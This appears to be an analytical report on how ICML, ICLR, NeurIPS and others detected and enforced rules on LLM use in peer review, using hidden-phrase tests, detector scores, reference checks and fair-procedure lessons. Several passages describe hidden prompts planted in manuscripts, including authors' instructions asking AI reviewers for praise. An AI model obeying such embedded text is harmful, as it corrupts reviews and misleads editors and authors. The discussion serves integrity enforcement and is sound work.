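A match shows that an LLM processed the manuscript and that some of its output ended up in the review, which is all organisers need to show under a ban. It doesn't show where the opinions came from, because a reviewer could have given the LLM the paper together with a page of their own notes. *AI's latest casualty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the 51 people with the most flags had probably outsourced the thinking itself, a reasonable suspicion that the hidden phrases can't confirm.

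Kim and colleagues report that the same test flagged roughly 1,000 of the 34,000 reviews under ICML's permissive policy, or about 2.9%. ICML penalised none of the reviewers. The permissive policy let them upload papers to privacy-compliant LLMs and have an LLM polish their reviews, so a reviewer who did both in the same chat could have ended up with the phrases in their review without breaking a rule. Many of the other flagged reviews were probably drafts of the kind the policy forbade, but the test flags both.

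The rate under the ban was about half as high, at 1.5%. The ban may have discouraged LLM use, but those who used one anyway had more reason to check for hidden phrases.

The test is better suited to a rule against uploading manuscripts than to a rule against delegating judgement. NeurIPS, like Elsevier, banned reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots. Under such a rule, a match from a properly randomised test is good evidence of a violation, whatever the reviewer asked the LLM to do. But a match doesn't prove a leak, because an LLM running on the reviewer's own computer could insert the phrases too.

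### How much the test misses

The test can catch only reviewers who give the manuscript to an LLM that obeys the hidden instructions and then submit the output with the phrases still in it. Agarwal and colleagues describe these reviewers as the most careless. Reviewers could also have read public accounts of the test during almost the whole reviewing period.

About 10,700 of the 17,310 main-track ICML reviewers worked under the ban, and the test caught 506 of them, almost 5%. In the survey, which excluded those already caught, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM. If the respondents were typical, about 2,300 more people had broken the ban, and the test caught fewer than one violator in five.

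Some of the people the test missed will have had an LLM polish a draft without giving it the paper, which is arguably the least serious way to break a ban. An LLM that never receives the manuscript doesn't see the instructions in it, so at venues that allow polishing, the test also won't catch the honest non-native speakers whom detectors tend to flag.

A review without the phrases is no evidence that the reviewer complied. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) makes the same point about hidden instructions in homework, where a student can use an LLM without giving it the hidden text.

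### Deception, trust and consent

Some reviewers object to the test because it hides things from volunteers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover who reviewed for NeurIPS, wrote that "designing a trap that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship" between a venue and its reviewers. Atito called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the bigger problems with peer review unsolved, and said people blame reviewers too much.

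ICML's organisers also appealed to trust. Agarwal and colleagues argued that reviewing depends on people keeping their agreements, and that acting against people who break them protects everyone else. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair and one of the test's inventors, told The Transmitter that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support". That is an organiser's impression, not a poll result, but authors who have received careless AI reviews have an obvious reason to approve.

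ICML reviewers had agreed to the rule and knew the penalty. According to ICML's reviewer instructions, the review form required them to affirm that they had followed their assigned policy and that any deviation could lead to "desk rejection of my own submissions". They had not explicitly agreed to hidden text in the files. A venue could fix this by announcing beforehand that papers may contain hidden checks. More reviewers would then look for the phrases, so the test would catch fewer violations, but chance matches would not produce more false positives.

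ICML also appears to apply a double standard, because it forbids authors from hiding prompts in their papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that authors have used such prompts to ask AI reviewers for praise, and that some have ended up in published papers. ICML's rule targets text meant to manipulate an LLM, for instance into writing a favourable review. On 14 February 2026, two days after reviewing began, ICML added that it would not penalise authors whose prompts only try to detect LLM use. This makes the rule more consistent, but finding an author's phrase in a review is much weaker evidence of LLM use than finding ICML's. The author may have chosen a common expression, and nobody can calculate an error rate unless the phrase was drawn at random.

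Hidden prompts can also harm authors who did nothing wrong. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which made the NeurIPS prompts visible. He assumed the authors had planted them and initially rejected the first paper. He withdrew the flag after finding prompts in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit. NeurIPS says it tells reviewers who report the prompts not to penalise the paper, but that doesn't help authors whose reviewers don't report them. ICML told reviewers who suspected a hidden prompt to report it and "review the rest of the paper as normal". Any venue that uses the test should give the same instruction. It should also check whether screen readers read the hidden text aloud to blind reviewers.

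### Evidence an area chair can check

Some reviews contain evidence that needs neither a detector nor a hidden prompt. How much it proves depends on the venue's rule.

| Evidence | Under a no-LLM policy | Under a polishing-only policy |
|---|---|---|
| Both randomly drawn phrases | Shows a violation | Shows a violation if reviewers may not give the paper to an LLM |
| Leftover chatbot text | Shows a violation, unless the reviewer was quoting it | Depends on what the reviewer had asked for |
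| Invented reference | Grounds for asking the reviewer | Grounds for asking the reviewer |
| Comments on content the paper lacks | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Log from a tool the venue supplies | Rarely available, since a ban leaves little reason to supply one | Can show exactly what the reviewer asked for |

LLMs sometimes invent references that look real. People also get references wrong, so an area chair should first search for the title and the authors separately. A reference with a wrong year or a misspelt name will usually still lead to a real paper. If the searches find nothing, the area chair can ask the reviewer for a copy. A reviewer who can't provide one has evidently criticised the authors without checking the source, which is careless whether the reviewer or an LLM made it up.

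A rule about accuracy is therefore easier to enforce than a rule about tools. ICLR's 2026 policy forbids reviewers from making false or misleading claims "whether or not" they use an LLM, so organisers only have to show that the claim is false or misleading. ICML's penalties for hallucinated content work the same way. But ICML also tells area chairs to report hallucinations as a possible sign that an LLM wrote the whole review. That is a much bigger inference, because the permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand related work, and an invented reference could have ended up in a review the reviewer otherwise wrote alone.

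If a venue uses made-up citations as its hidden phrases, its own instructions will put fake references into reviews. An area chair who doesn't know this might count the fake citation as a hallucination and its match with the hidden phrase as separate confirmation of AI use, although they are the same piece of evidence. The authors might also waste time looking for the source.

A review may criticise something that isn't in the paper, such as results on a dataset the authors never used. The area chair can check this against the manuscript, but the mistake doesn't prove that the reviewer used AI, because a tired person reviewing five papers can easily mix two of them up. A complaint that something is missing from the paper is even weaker evidence. ICML expects reviewers to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily the appendices, so a reviewer who asks for an experiment that is in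 the appendix may have read everything required.

Authors often see such mistakes as proof of an AI review. The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs* describes researchers who pulled submissions from ICLR 2026 because their reviewers had apparently not read them. They may have been right that AI wrote the reviews, but people were reviewing papers they had barely read long before chatbots existed.

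Leftover chatbot text is better evidence of LLM use. Retraction Watch keeps a public list of papers and peer reviews that show signs of ChatGPT's writing. A leftover sentence can also suggest what the reviewer asked the chatbot to do. "Here is a more polished version of your review" suggests editing, which many venues allow, while "Here is a critical review of the attached manuscript" suggests writing the review itself, which hardly any allow. Such leftovers are presumably rare, because a reviewer only has to read the review once to notice them.

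Logs could show things that the finished text can't, such as whether an LLM polished a draft or expanded a few notes. In *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) propose that venues have reviewers use an approved tool that logs their use. If the log is complete enough, organisers can look up what the reviewer asked for instead of estimating the probability of a violation. According to Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, NeurIPS 2026 already limited reviewers to a conference-approved LLM, and only for certain papers.

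A log can also clear an honest reviewer by showing that they pasted in a finished draft and asked only for better grammar. But it covers only the approved tool, so a reviewer with an empty log may have used no AI or may have used a private chatbot account. Logs also contain reviewers' unfinished thoughts and parts of confidential papers, so a venue that keeps them has to decide who may read them, for what purpose, and when to delete them. If reviewers expect organisers to browse their questions, some will use private accounts instead.

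## Detector scores as a filter and as a verdict at ICLR and NeurIPS

Most organisers have only a detector's score to go on, without hidden phrases or logs. They can use the score to choose which texts a person should check, or to decide the outcome. In 2026, ICLR used scores to point people to suspicious reviews and papers. The Position Paper Track at NeurIPS rejected papers largely because of their scores.

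### What ICLR said it would punish

For its 2026 conference, ICLR required reviewers to disclose LLM use and take responsibility for their reviews. It derived these requirements from its existing Code of Ethics, so reviewers who broke them faced the code's penalties, including desk rejection of all their own submissions. If an author hid an instruction to praise the paper and a reviewer submitted an LLM-written review that followed it, ICLR would treat this as collusion and hold both accountable.

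In November 2025, as complaints about AI-written reviews spread, ICLR announced how it would enforce these rules. Detectors would flag papers and reviews for area chairs and senior area chairs to check. The organisers promised to act against a paper only if a chair found "concrete evidence", such as a false claim or an invented reference. Authors who had received a bad review could report its errors in a confidential message.

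Some reviews at the time contained errors that anyone with the paper could confirm. The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes one that complained of "too much empty space", probably because the LLM couldn't read the figures. Another said that information was missing when the paper contained it, and the authors withdrew their submission.

ICLR also threatened to desk-reject papers that used LLMs extensively without disclosing it. But an undisclosed AI-written paper with no errors doesn't contain the kind of concrete evidence ICLR required. In practice, the organisers could enforce disclosure only against authors who had also been careless.

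### Two detectors and an area chair

ICLR ran two detectors on all 76,139 reviews. It told area chairs only about reviews that both detectors had labelled as entirely LLM-generated (*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, ICLR, 2026). Area chairs were to weigh this when deciding whether to report a review as low-quality, much as they would if a review were unusually short. The organisers did not want to punish reviewers who made reasonable judgements but used an LLM to write them up.

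Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false flags, but the size of the reduction depends on how often both mislabel the same reviews. ICLR did not name its detectors. Suppose they performed like Pangram and GPTZero in Saha and colleagues' tests, where Pangram labelled 3.1% of polished reviews "AI" and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. Among 30,000 polished reviews, both would flag about 32 if their errors were independent, and 930 if GPTZero mislabelled every review that Pangram did.

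A wrong flag at ICLR harmed the reviewer much less than an accusation would have. An area chair read the review with some suspicion but could leave it alone if it was good. The suspicion may still have done harm, since an area chair who has just seen a review classified as entirely machine-written may be quicker to call it shallow. ICLR could have measured this effect by withholding the flags from a random half of area chairs and comparing how often the two groups reported flagged reviews.

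The filter also depended on area chairs having time to use it, and many had very little. Midway through the discussion period, somebody exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website ICLR used for peer review, and released the identities of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR reset the scores, froze the discussion and assigned new area chairs to every submission. The new area chairs then had to work out where the interrupted discussions would have led.

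ICLR had promised in November to report on the rejected papers and irresponsible reviewers "in a transparent manner". The retrospective doesn't report how many reviews both detectors flagged, how many of those reviews the area chairs judged to be poor, or how many reviewers faced any consequence. The only penalty it mentions for bad reviewing is removal from the pool after repeated reports. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether the detectors led area chairs to bad reviews that they would otherwise have missed.

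### References that don't exist

ICLR's reference check is a better example of software and people dividing the work. A program extracted the references from each submission and looked for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web. It made many mistakes, such as flagging references in which authors had translated a non-English title. Area chairs checked the flagged references, then the programme chairs checked them all again, so at least three people looked at every paper with a flagged reference. ICLR desk-rejected the papers with references confirmed to be invented and let their authors appeal.

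The high error rate did little damage because a person could look up whether each publication existed. ICLR desk-rejected 779 papers, about 4% of submissions, for procedural and content violations of all kinds, and says the references partly explain the high number.

ACL, the Association for Computational Linguistics' main conference, did something similar at a later stage. According to its *Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References*, an automated system and then human experts found citations to non-existent work in over 100 papers already accepted to ACL 2026. Reviewers had caught many other cases earlier but had evidently missed these.

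Checks like these miss papers and reviews that contain no false statements but have little value. ICLR argues that AI systems have poor taste in research questions even when they get the details right. It cites a post in which the chairs of COLM, a language-model conference with a similar disclosure rule, complained of "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability". A search for invented references would not flag a correct but pointless theory paper or a review that lists accurate but trivial weaknesses, so an area chair has to judge those on their merits.

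### Asking for the draft at ICLR 2027

For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* newly requires anyone who uses an LLM to generate or edit any part of a review to also submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the LLM. A reviewer who polished the text over several rounds must supply what they typed in every round. Authors don't see this material, but senior area chairs and programme chairs may. The organisers say that they and the authors would rather read unedited thoughts, and suggest that reviewers consider skipping the LLM and submitting the original.

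The draft lets organisers compare its content with the submitted review's instead of guessing from the review's wording. They can see, for example, that the draft contains three criticisms and the review seven. ICLR treats a substantial mismatch as misrepresentation, and does the same if a reviewer has an LLM write the "original" assessment. Penalties can include desk rejection of all the reviewer's papers or limits on submitting to future conferences. The policy doesn't define a substantial mismatch, and an honest reviewer may well think of another objection while revising.

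The new rule also makes detector flags easier to interpret. In 2026, ICLR required disclosure but no draft, so if a reviewer admitted to polishing a flagged review, AI could have done anything from tidying the text to writing all of it. In 2027, that reviewer can point to a draft. If a reviewer declares no AI use and a detector flags the review, either the reviewer broke the disclosure rule or the detector misjudged unaided human writing. The best detectors make that mistake very rarely, but they wrongly label around 3% of polished reviews. A disclosure rule with no exception for light editing therefore lets the organisers use detectors to check whether AI was used at all, which they do best, instead of to tell polished reviews from fully delegated ones, which they do worst.

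Checking reviewers' drafts doesn't remove the need for care. ICLR reserves the right to use detectors as well as drafts "to identify errors resulting from inappropriate LM usage". A reviewer who accepted a few grammar suggestions may not realise that they had anything to declare. A dishonest reviewer can have an LLM write the review first and then produce a rough draft to match, perhaps retyping it by hand. That takes more effort than writing a few honest notes, but no more than reading a difficult paper.

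In a Mastodon post, Hiemstra (2026) puts submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000, about three times the 2026 number. With about four reviews per paper, as in 2026, the conference would receive over 200,000 reviews. Partly to keep the load manageable, ICLR capped submissions at 20 per author and allowed each author only one paper on which no author qualified as a reviewer. Senior area chairs can't compare every pair of draft and review at this scale, so software will probably have to choose which pairs they read.

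### A human-writing rule for position papers

A position paper argues for a view, such as how a field should conduct its research, instead of reporting new results. NeurIPS had a different AI policy for its 2026 Position Paper Track than for the main conference. It required human authors to write the final paper substantially themselves. They could use AI in the research behind the paper, but could use it on the text only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". When submitting, they had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

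The track's chairs, Alex Lu, Seth Lazar and David Rugamer, and their two assistant chairs explained the rule and its enforcement in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*. They argued that AI-written text is often slick but can drift from what its authors meant, and that submitting it leaves reviewers to check it. Even if the text is sound, readers can't tell who deserves credit for the ideas.

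ICLR's rules concerned errors, so it could look for them. The NeurIPS rule concerned who had written the text, which no reader can establish by studying it. That left the NeurIPS chairs with authors' declarations, which they considered insufficient given the number of suspicious papers, and scores from the detector Pangram.

Pangram normally splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows flagged, so a paper can score 100% even if AI did not write every word.

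Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100% on Pangram. The chairs were surprised and ran Pangram on papers from other venues, including FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability whose papers resemble position papers.

| Papers | Number | Score of at least 50% | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 28.2% |
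| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

### Shorter windows

A window of 300 words could be flagged because of one AI-written paragraph, which would make a mostly human paper look more AI-written than it was. The chairs therefore tried windows of about 100 and 50 words. Shorter windows locate AI text more precisely but give the detector less text to work with. The chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers to see how much AI text the detector would miss.

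| Window length | Average score of the ten ChatGPT papers | ChatGPT papers scoring at least 90% | Submissions scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 words | 61.8% | 0% | Not reported |
| About 100 words | 91% | 70% | 12.7% |
| 250–350 words | 100% | 100% | 42.7% |

The chairs chose 100-word windows. This was a concession to authors, since a 90% cut-off would now miss three of the ten test papers written entirely by ChatGPT. With long windows, 42.7% of submissions had scored at least 90%. If all of these had resembled the ChatGPT papers, about 30% of submissions should still have scored that high with the shorter windows, but only 12.7% did. Many of the submissions that dropped below 90% were probably mixtures of human and AI writing, though ten test papers from one chatbot are a weak basis for comparison.

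### The thresholds and the additional factors

| Outcome | Score | Additional factor | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk rejection, normally without appeal | At least 90% | None | 77 |
| Desk rejection, normally without appeal | At least 80% | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this score, or had another desk rejection | 79 |
| Desk rejection, normally without appeal | At least 50% | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or made no declaration | 22 |
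| Rejection unless the authors supplied evidence | 80% to under 90% | None | 123 |

The first three rows total 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, and the last row accounts for 12.7%. The 12.7% of submissions that scored at least 90% should come to about 123 papers, not 77. The chairs don't explain the difference, but they may have counted the other 46 under the additional factors.

Another 300 or so papers whose authors had declared some AI use scored at least 50% but below 80%, and went on to review. The chairs were therefore lenient towards authors who disclosed AI use, even when Pangram flagged half of the paper or more.

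The row with the lowest threshold may be the best justified. If authors say they used no AI and Pangram flags half of their paper, the strength of that evidence depends on how often Pangram flags that much of unaided human writing. It did so for none of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022. However, some authors in this row had only failed to fill in the declaration, rather than falsely denied using AI.

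The additional factors in the second row are harder to defend as evidence. Somebody who submits several solo papers may be more likely to have generated them, but the number of papers doesn't show how that person wrote any particular one. Another desk rejection is weaker evidence than it seems if it was also based on a Pangram score. An author whose style or editing tool sets off the detector will set it off in every submission, and under this rule the second false positive would deprive them of the appeal they might have won after the first. A paper could also fail because of one co-author's record elsewhere.

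### Testing the validation

The chairs tested whether Pangram flags permitted uses of AI. They took a random 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 change it in different ways. Proofreading and light copy-editing were clearly permitted. Heavier line editing, reorganising an argument and translation were borderline, and writing a passage from a one-sentence plan was clearly forbidden. Pangram flagged the forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones. When GPT-5.5 completed a truncated human passage, Pangram never flagged the result if GPT-5.5 had written 20% or less of it.

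The chairs acknowledge that ten passages is a small sample. With no false flags in ten, the true false-flag rate for a given kind of editing could be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence. Testing several kinds of editing on the same ten passages helps only a little, because a passage that is easy to recognise as human will probably remain so however it is edited.

Pangram's error rate also depends on which LLM was used. In Saha and colleagues' tests, Pangram wrongly labeled reviews polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen 3 about ten times as often as those polished by GPT-5. A test using only GPT-5.5 may have shown Pangram at its best, but authors could use any LLM.

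The 159 papers from FAccT 2022 predate ChatGPT, so they show how Pangram scores unaided writing but not how it scores writing with the copy-editing that the track allowed. None of them scored high, but the true rate of high scores for such writing could still be up to about 1.9%, which would mean 18 wrongful rejections if all 969 submissions had been written unaided. The published FAccT results also cover only the long windows, while the chairs based their decisions on short ones.

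Other evidence makes a false positive rate near 1.9% on unaided papers very unlikely. The chairs cite internal and external audits that put the rate below 0.1%. When critics accused Pangram of racism in autumn 2026, the blog post *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* replied that they had cherry-picked examples and that large audits found no higher error rate for non-native English writers. It also reported that a bounty programme had found its first false positive on a long pre-2020 text, a poem that repeats the same six words four thousand times. But it added that Pangram may not be reliable on every kind of human text.

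The chairs' comparison with other venues is the best evidence that permitted editing rarely produces a very high score. Many authors at FAccT 2025 and in the 2026 datasets track must have polished their papers with LLMs, yet no FAccT papers and 2.1% of datasets-track papers scored 100%. If polishing alone were enough to produce that score, both figures should have been much higher. However, position-paper authors may edit more heavily, since their papers consist almost entirely of argument.

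### Many flagged windows in one paper

Saha and colleagues concluded that their results on polished reviews did not necessarily undermine the NeurIPS rejections, because the 3% error rate applies to a single window rather than a whole paper. The chairs rejected papers in which at least half of the windows were flagged, and usually many more. It is hard to imagine the detector making dozens of separate mistakes in the same paper.

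If errors in different windows are independent, the chance that Pangram wrongly flags at least m of a paper's n windows is:

P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to n

Here p is the chance of wrongly flagging one window, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j windows out of n. A 6,000-word paper has about 60 windows of 100 words. Even if p were 26%, the highest rate compatible with the chairs' ten passages, the chance of scoring at least 50% would be about 1 in 17,000, and the chance of scoring at least 80% would be less than one in a quadrillion.

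This argument fails if the errors aren't independent, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge. An author's style or the editing could cause detector errors throughout a paper. Someone who copy-edits a whole paper normally uses one LLM and one prompt, so if that combination causes an error on one page, it will probably cause errors on the others.

Suppose 500 authors polish their papers within the rules and Pangram wrongly flags 3% of all their windows. If the errors are independent, almost no paper will score 80% or higher. If the errors all come from 15 authors whose editing triggers the detector in every window, those 15 papers will score 100%. The error rate per window is the same in both cases, so a test on isolated passages can't distinguish between them.

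The chairs could have tested this with the 159 FAccT papers they already had. They could have used several LLMs to polish each paper in full, with prompts that authors commonly use, and scored the results with 100-word windows. A few papers scoring above 80% would have been a serious warning, while finding no such papers would have been much better evidence than the ten passages.

### Who had to prove what

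Authors had until 15 June 2026 to show that the 123 papers had followed the rule. For each paper, they had to give the chairs a link to an online version with its revision history and identify three versions in that history: a draft from before any AI editing that already contained the substance of the argument, the version immediately after the heaviest AI edits, and the version submitted. They also had to supply an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its work afterwards. The chairs were willing to consider equivalent evidence if the authors justified it.

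The chairs defended this burden by arguing that extensive but responsible AI use often looks the same as a violation. Telling them apart takes work, and they thought it wrong to make the research community do that work when authors had created the difficulty. In their view, authors could avoid the problem by limiting their AI use, and those who didn't should keep records.

That is a reasonable way to divide the burden among people who did use AI extensively, especially since they had attested that they hadn't broken the rule. It is a poor argument for putting the burden on an author the detector wrongly flagged, who did nothing to create the difficulty. The argument applies only if a high score establishes extensive use, so how well the detector was validated affects the procedure's fairness as well as its accuracy.

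The policy that the chairs reproduce called for a declaration from authors, not a revision history. An author who wrote in a shared online editor would have a revision history anyway, but someone who worked on their own computer and overwrote the file might have nothing to show. The requirement to demonstrate human edits after the AI's changes also went beyond the rule. An author who had an LLM correct the grammar, read the result carefully and found nothing to change would have complied but had no human edits to show.

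Authors who said they had used no AI were in the weakest position. If their paper scored at least 50%, it was rejected without the normal right of appeal. Only authors who admitted some use could be invited to provide evidence. If Pangram wrongly flagged a paper written without AI, its author could have had a complete set of drafts but no regular way to present them.

The chairs announced their decisions before the deadline, so their post couldn't report how many of the 123 appeals succeeded. That number would help show whether the 80% threshold was too low, though a failed appeal might mean only that an author hadn't kept the drafts. The chairs could also have invited a random sample of authors from the 178 papers rejected without appeal to submit the same evidence, and used the results to estimate how many of those rejections were mistaken.

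## Handling a suspected violation fairly

Editors have little official guidance on what to do when they suspect a reviewer of breaking a rule on AI. Zhou and Soulière (2025), in *From Detection to Disclosure*, wrote that there was no uniform, formal guidance even on undisclosed AI use by authors. Soulière sits on the council of COPE, the publication ethics committee, and Zhou advises it, but the views were their own. They recommend that editors "query but don't accuse" by asking neutrally whether the person used any AI tools, and then act in proportion to the evidence. COPE's flowchart on faked reviews, *Peer review manipulation suspected during the peer review process* (2018), also has the editor contact the reviewer first, and treats a reviewer who made a naive or genuine mistake differently from one who gives an unsatisfactory answer.

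Universities have handled far more AI cases than journals have, and courts and an ombudsman have reviewed some of the university cases. Students usually have more at stake than volunteer reviewers, and may have legal rights that reviewers lack. But in both settings, the evidence often consists of a finished text, a detector score and the accused person's denial.

### Discounting a review or punishing a reviewer

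An area chair can disregard a bad review without knowing how the reviewer produced it. If a review says an experiment is missing when it is on page 6, the chair only has to check that page. Punishing the reviewer, however, requires proof that they broke a rule.

| Measure | What the organisers need to show |
|---|---|
| Asking the reviewer to explain or support a criticism | That the question is reasonable |
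| Giving the review less weight, or finding another reviewer | That its criticisms are wrong, vague or unsupported |
| Sending a formal warning | That the reviewer more likely than not broke the rule |
| Removing the reviewer for misconduct | Clear proof of a violation |
| Rejecting the reviewer's own paper | Clear proof, and that the reviewer knew of this penalty beforehand |
| Giving the reviewer's name to other venues | Clear proof, after any appeal has failed |

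Organisers who confuse a review's quality with the question of whether an LLM wrote it may keep a worthless review because they can't prove LLM use. They may also mistakenly treat a review's shallowness as confirmation of a detector's flag.

The closest parallel to peer review among the university cases involved feedback on a dissertation. It appears in *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a series of case summaries from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales. A business student complained that the feedback was too generic and that a detector had classed part of it as AI-generated. The university answered that its markers used a template and that the tone was the same in the flagged and unflagged parts. The OIA decided that the university could reasonably give more weight to the marker's account of how they worked than to the detector.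 The OIA's rules exclude academic judgement, so it could not consider whether the feedback was any good, but an area chair can judge the content of a review directly.

### From the complaint to the published count

| Step | Reason for it | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the complaint or flag | Later readers can see what started the case | Authors report mostly the reviews that reject their papers |
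| 2. Check that the rule was clear and the reviewer accepted it | People can't follow a rule they didn't know or understand | The rule bans "AI" but doesn't mention grammar checkers |
| 3. Look for evidence independent of the score | A detector may have reacted to permitted help | Organisers run a second detector and count it as independent |
| 4. Send the reviewer the allegation and the evidence | Nobody can answer evidence they haven't seen | The message gives a percentage and no passages |
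| 5. Allow time to answer | The reviewer may have to find old notes or get advice | The organisers ask months later, when the reviewer has forgotten the paper |
| 6. Have someone without a conflict decide | An accuser has a reason to defend the accusation | The decision-maker approves the accuser's report without examining it |
| 7. Choose a proportionate measure | Polishing one review is less serious than delegating five | Every violation carries the same penalty |
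| 8. Offer an appeal to a different person | Someone has to catch the first decision-maker's mistakes | The appeal comes too late to save a rejected paper |
| 9. Publish the number of cases and reversals | Outsiders can judge how well the procedure works | Organisers count the people they punished but not those they cleared |

A small journal can have one editor handle the first five steps and another make the decision. Even a busy conference can send a standard message and wait a week for a reply before it punishes anyone.

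### Whether the reviewer knew the rule

German courts have been strict with students about unclear rules. In December 2025, the Hamburg administrative court rejected a pupil's urgent application against a failing grade for a reading log. heise online's *Court* reports that using ChatGPT can count as deception even if a school's rules don't name it. *KI in Prüfungen* (Schwarz, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that AI help resembles having another person write the work, so the pupil could have used ChatGPT only if the school had explicitly allowed it.

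A venue shouldn't punish a reviewer for breaking an unwritten ban on AI, because some publishers allow uses that others forbid. An unwritten ban makes more sense for an exam, which is meant to measure what one person can do alone. The Scholarly Kitchen recommends that journals use their reviewer agreements to make clear that reviewers remain fully responsible for their reports, whatever tools they use.

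A signed declaration makes cases simpler. In one OIA case, a student told the examiners that AI had helped write a dissertation but hadn't mentioned it on the declaration form, and the student's complaint failed. The University of Kassel failed two students who had signed statements that they had worked without unauthorised help, and barred them from resitting. A court dismissed their claims in February 2026. According to a blog post by the company Acurio, the court held that a single undeclared use of generative AI was enough. Schwarz reports that one of the two judgments is final and the other is under appeal.

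### Evidence independent of the score

Randomly drawn hidden phrases, leftover chatbot text, invented references and a reviewer's pattern of work can all provide evidence without a detector. Sansing says that PREreview may investigate when somebody publishes several long reviews with the same structure within a short time. Such a pattern is a reason to ask questions but not proof, because a diligent reviewer may use a template, save up finished reviews and publish them together.

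Investigators can also compare the text with the person's other writing. In the Hamburg case, the teacher compared the reading log with a class test on the same book. The test, written eleven days after the pupil handed in the log, had far more mistakes (VG Hamburg, 2025). In an earlier case before the Munich administrative court, a university compared an applicant's essay with one from a previous application (VG München, 2023). Comparisons like these are less useful for reviews, because a non-native speaker who polishes their reviews with AI, as many venues allow, but writes quick messages to the area chair unaided will show the same contrast.

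People can also think they have independent evidence when they don't. In *Erfolgloser Eilantrag auf Zulassung zu einem Masterstudiengang* (2024), the Munich court considered a master's applicant whose essay a detector had rated 71% AI-generated. The court treated the score only as an indication and relied on two experienced examiners, who found that the flagged passages were fluent, dense and logically organised, while the others contained mistakes and clumsy phrases. The applicant objected that a real human check should work without the software's markings. That seems right, because the examiners were comparing passages that the detector had already sorted.

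The university also said that the examiners had confirmed nearly all of the detector's scores above 30%. Their agreement doesn't show that either was right. The essay's examples were better evidence. The weaker passages tended to describe cases from 2023, which chatbots at the time couldn't have known about, while a passage about a 2019 case had the typical AI structure. To get an independent opinion, organisers should give the checker the whole review without the score or highlighted passages, mixed in with several unflagged reviews.

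### Confidentiality when using a detector

ICML's duty of confidentiality covers area chairs as well as reviewers. An area chair who pastes a suspicious review into a free online detector gives a company a description of unpublished work, and the reviewer's name if it is in the file.

The pledge in Hullman and Siddiq's *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* (2026) is for reviewers who want to turn down papers that seem to be mostly AI-written, but it doesn't condone breaking a reviewer agreement by sending a confidential manuscript to a detection service. A blog at Newcastle University similarly warns that uploading students' work to unauthorised detectors is an improper way to obtain evidence.

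A venue that wants to use a detector should choose one centrally, get a contract that forbids the company from keeping the texts or training on them, and tell reviewers about it in advance. Only a few people should be able to run it, and they should remove names first. Running an open detector on the venue's own computer would avoid leaking the texts to a company, but the free ones miss many more AI-written reviews. European venues must also consider Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The Munich court mentioned it as another reason for a human check.

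### Notice and a chance to answer

The OIA's *Casework note* says universities should tell students in writing what rule they may have broken and why the university thinks so. Universities should also give students all the relevant evidence, including detector reports, in time for them to respond. The OIA says students were often dissatisfied because a university hadn't explained its conclusion or hadn't given them a fair chance to answer the evidence.

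In one case, a university called an international student to an oral exam about their coursework after Turnitin flagged it. The student received none of the evidence beforehand, and said they had trouble remembering the work because so much time had passed. The examiners tested the student's knowledge of the subject but never let them explain how they had written the assignment. The student had used Grammarly, believing this was permitted for non-native speakers. The OIA upheld the complaint and recommended a fresh decision.

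At another university, a student said in an oral exam that they had used Google to find synonyms because English wasn't their first language, and the panel mistook this for an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The panel also hadn't looked at drafts, which the university's procedure called for, or considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA recommended that the university reconsider the whole case, but considered its separate finding of collusion reasonable. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) cites the case as an example of unfairness to international students.

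An autistic student had been cleared after a detector flagged one of their essays. When the detector flagged another, a panel compared it with the student's other work but didn't share all of this evidence with the student. The panel also failed to consider the student's planning notes properly. The OIA recommended that the university reconsider the case, and the university then found no misconduct.

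A venue's message to a reviewer should quote the rule and the suspicious passages, ask how the reviewer prepared the review, invite notes or drafts, and name the person who will decide. Asking "Did you use any software to change the wording, and what did it change?" gets more useful answers than "Did you use AI?", because people disagree about whether Grammarly or a translation tool counts.

At ICML 2026, reviewers had to finish seven weeks before the conference announced its decisions. If organisers started promptly, that would leave time for an accused reviewer to respond and appeal. Organisers could set the suspicious review aside at once but keep the reviewer's own paper under review until the case was over, since rejecting the paper later is much easier than restarting its review.

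### Who has to prove what

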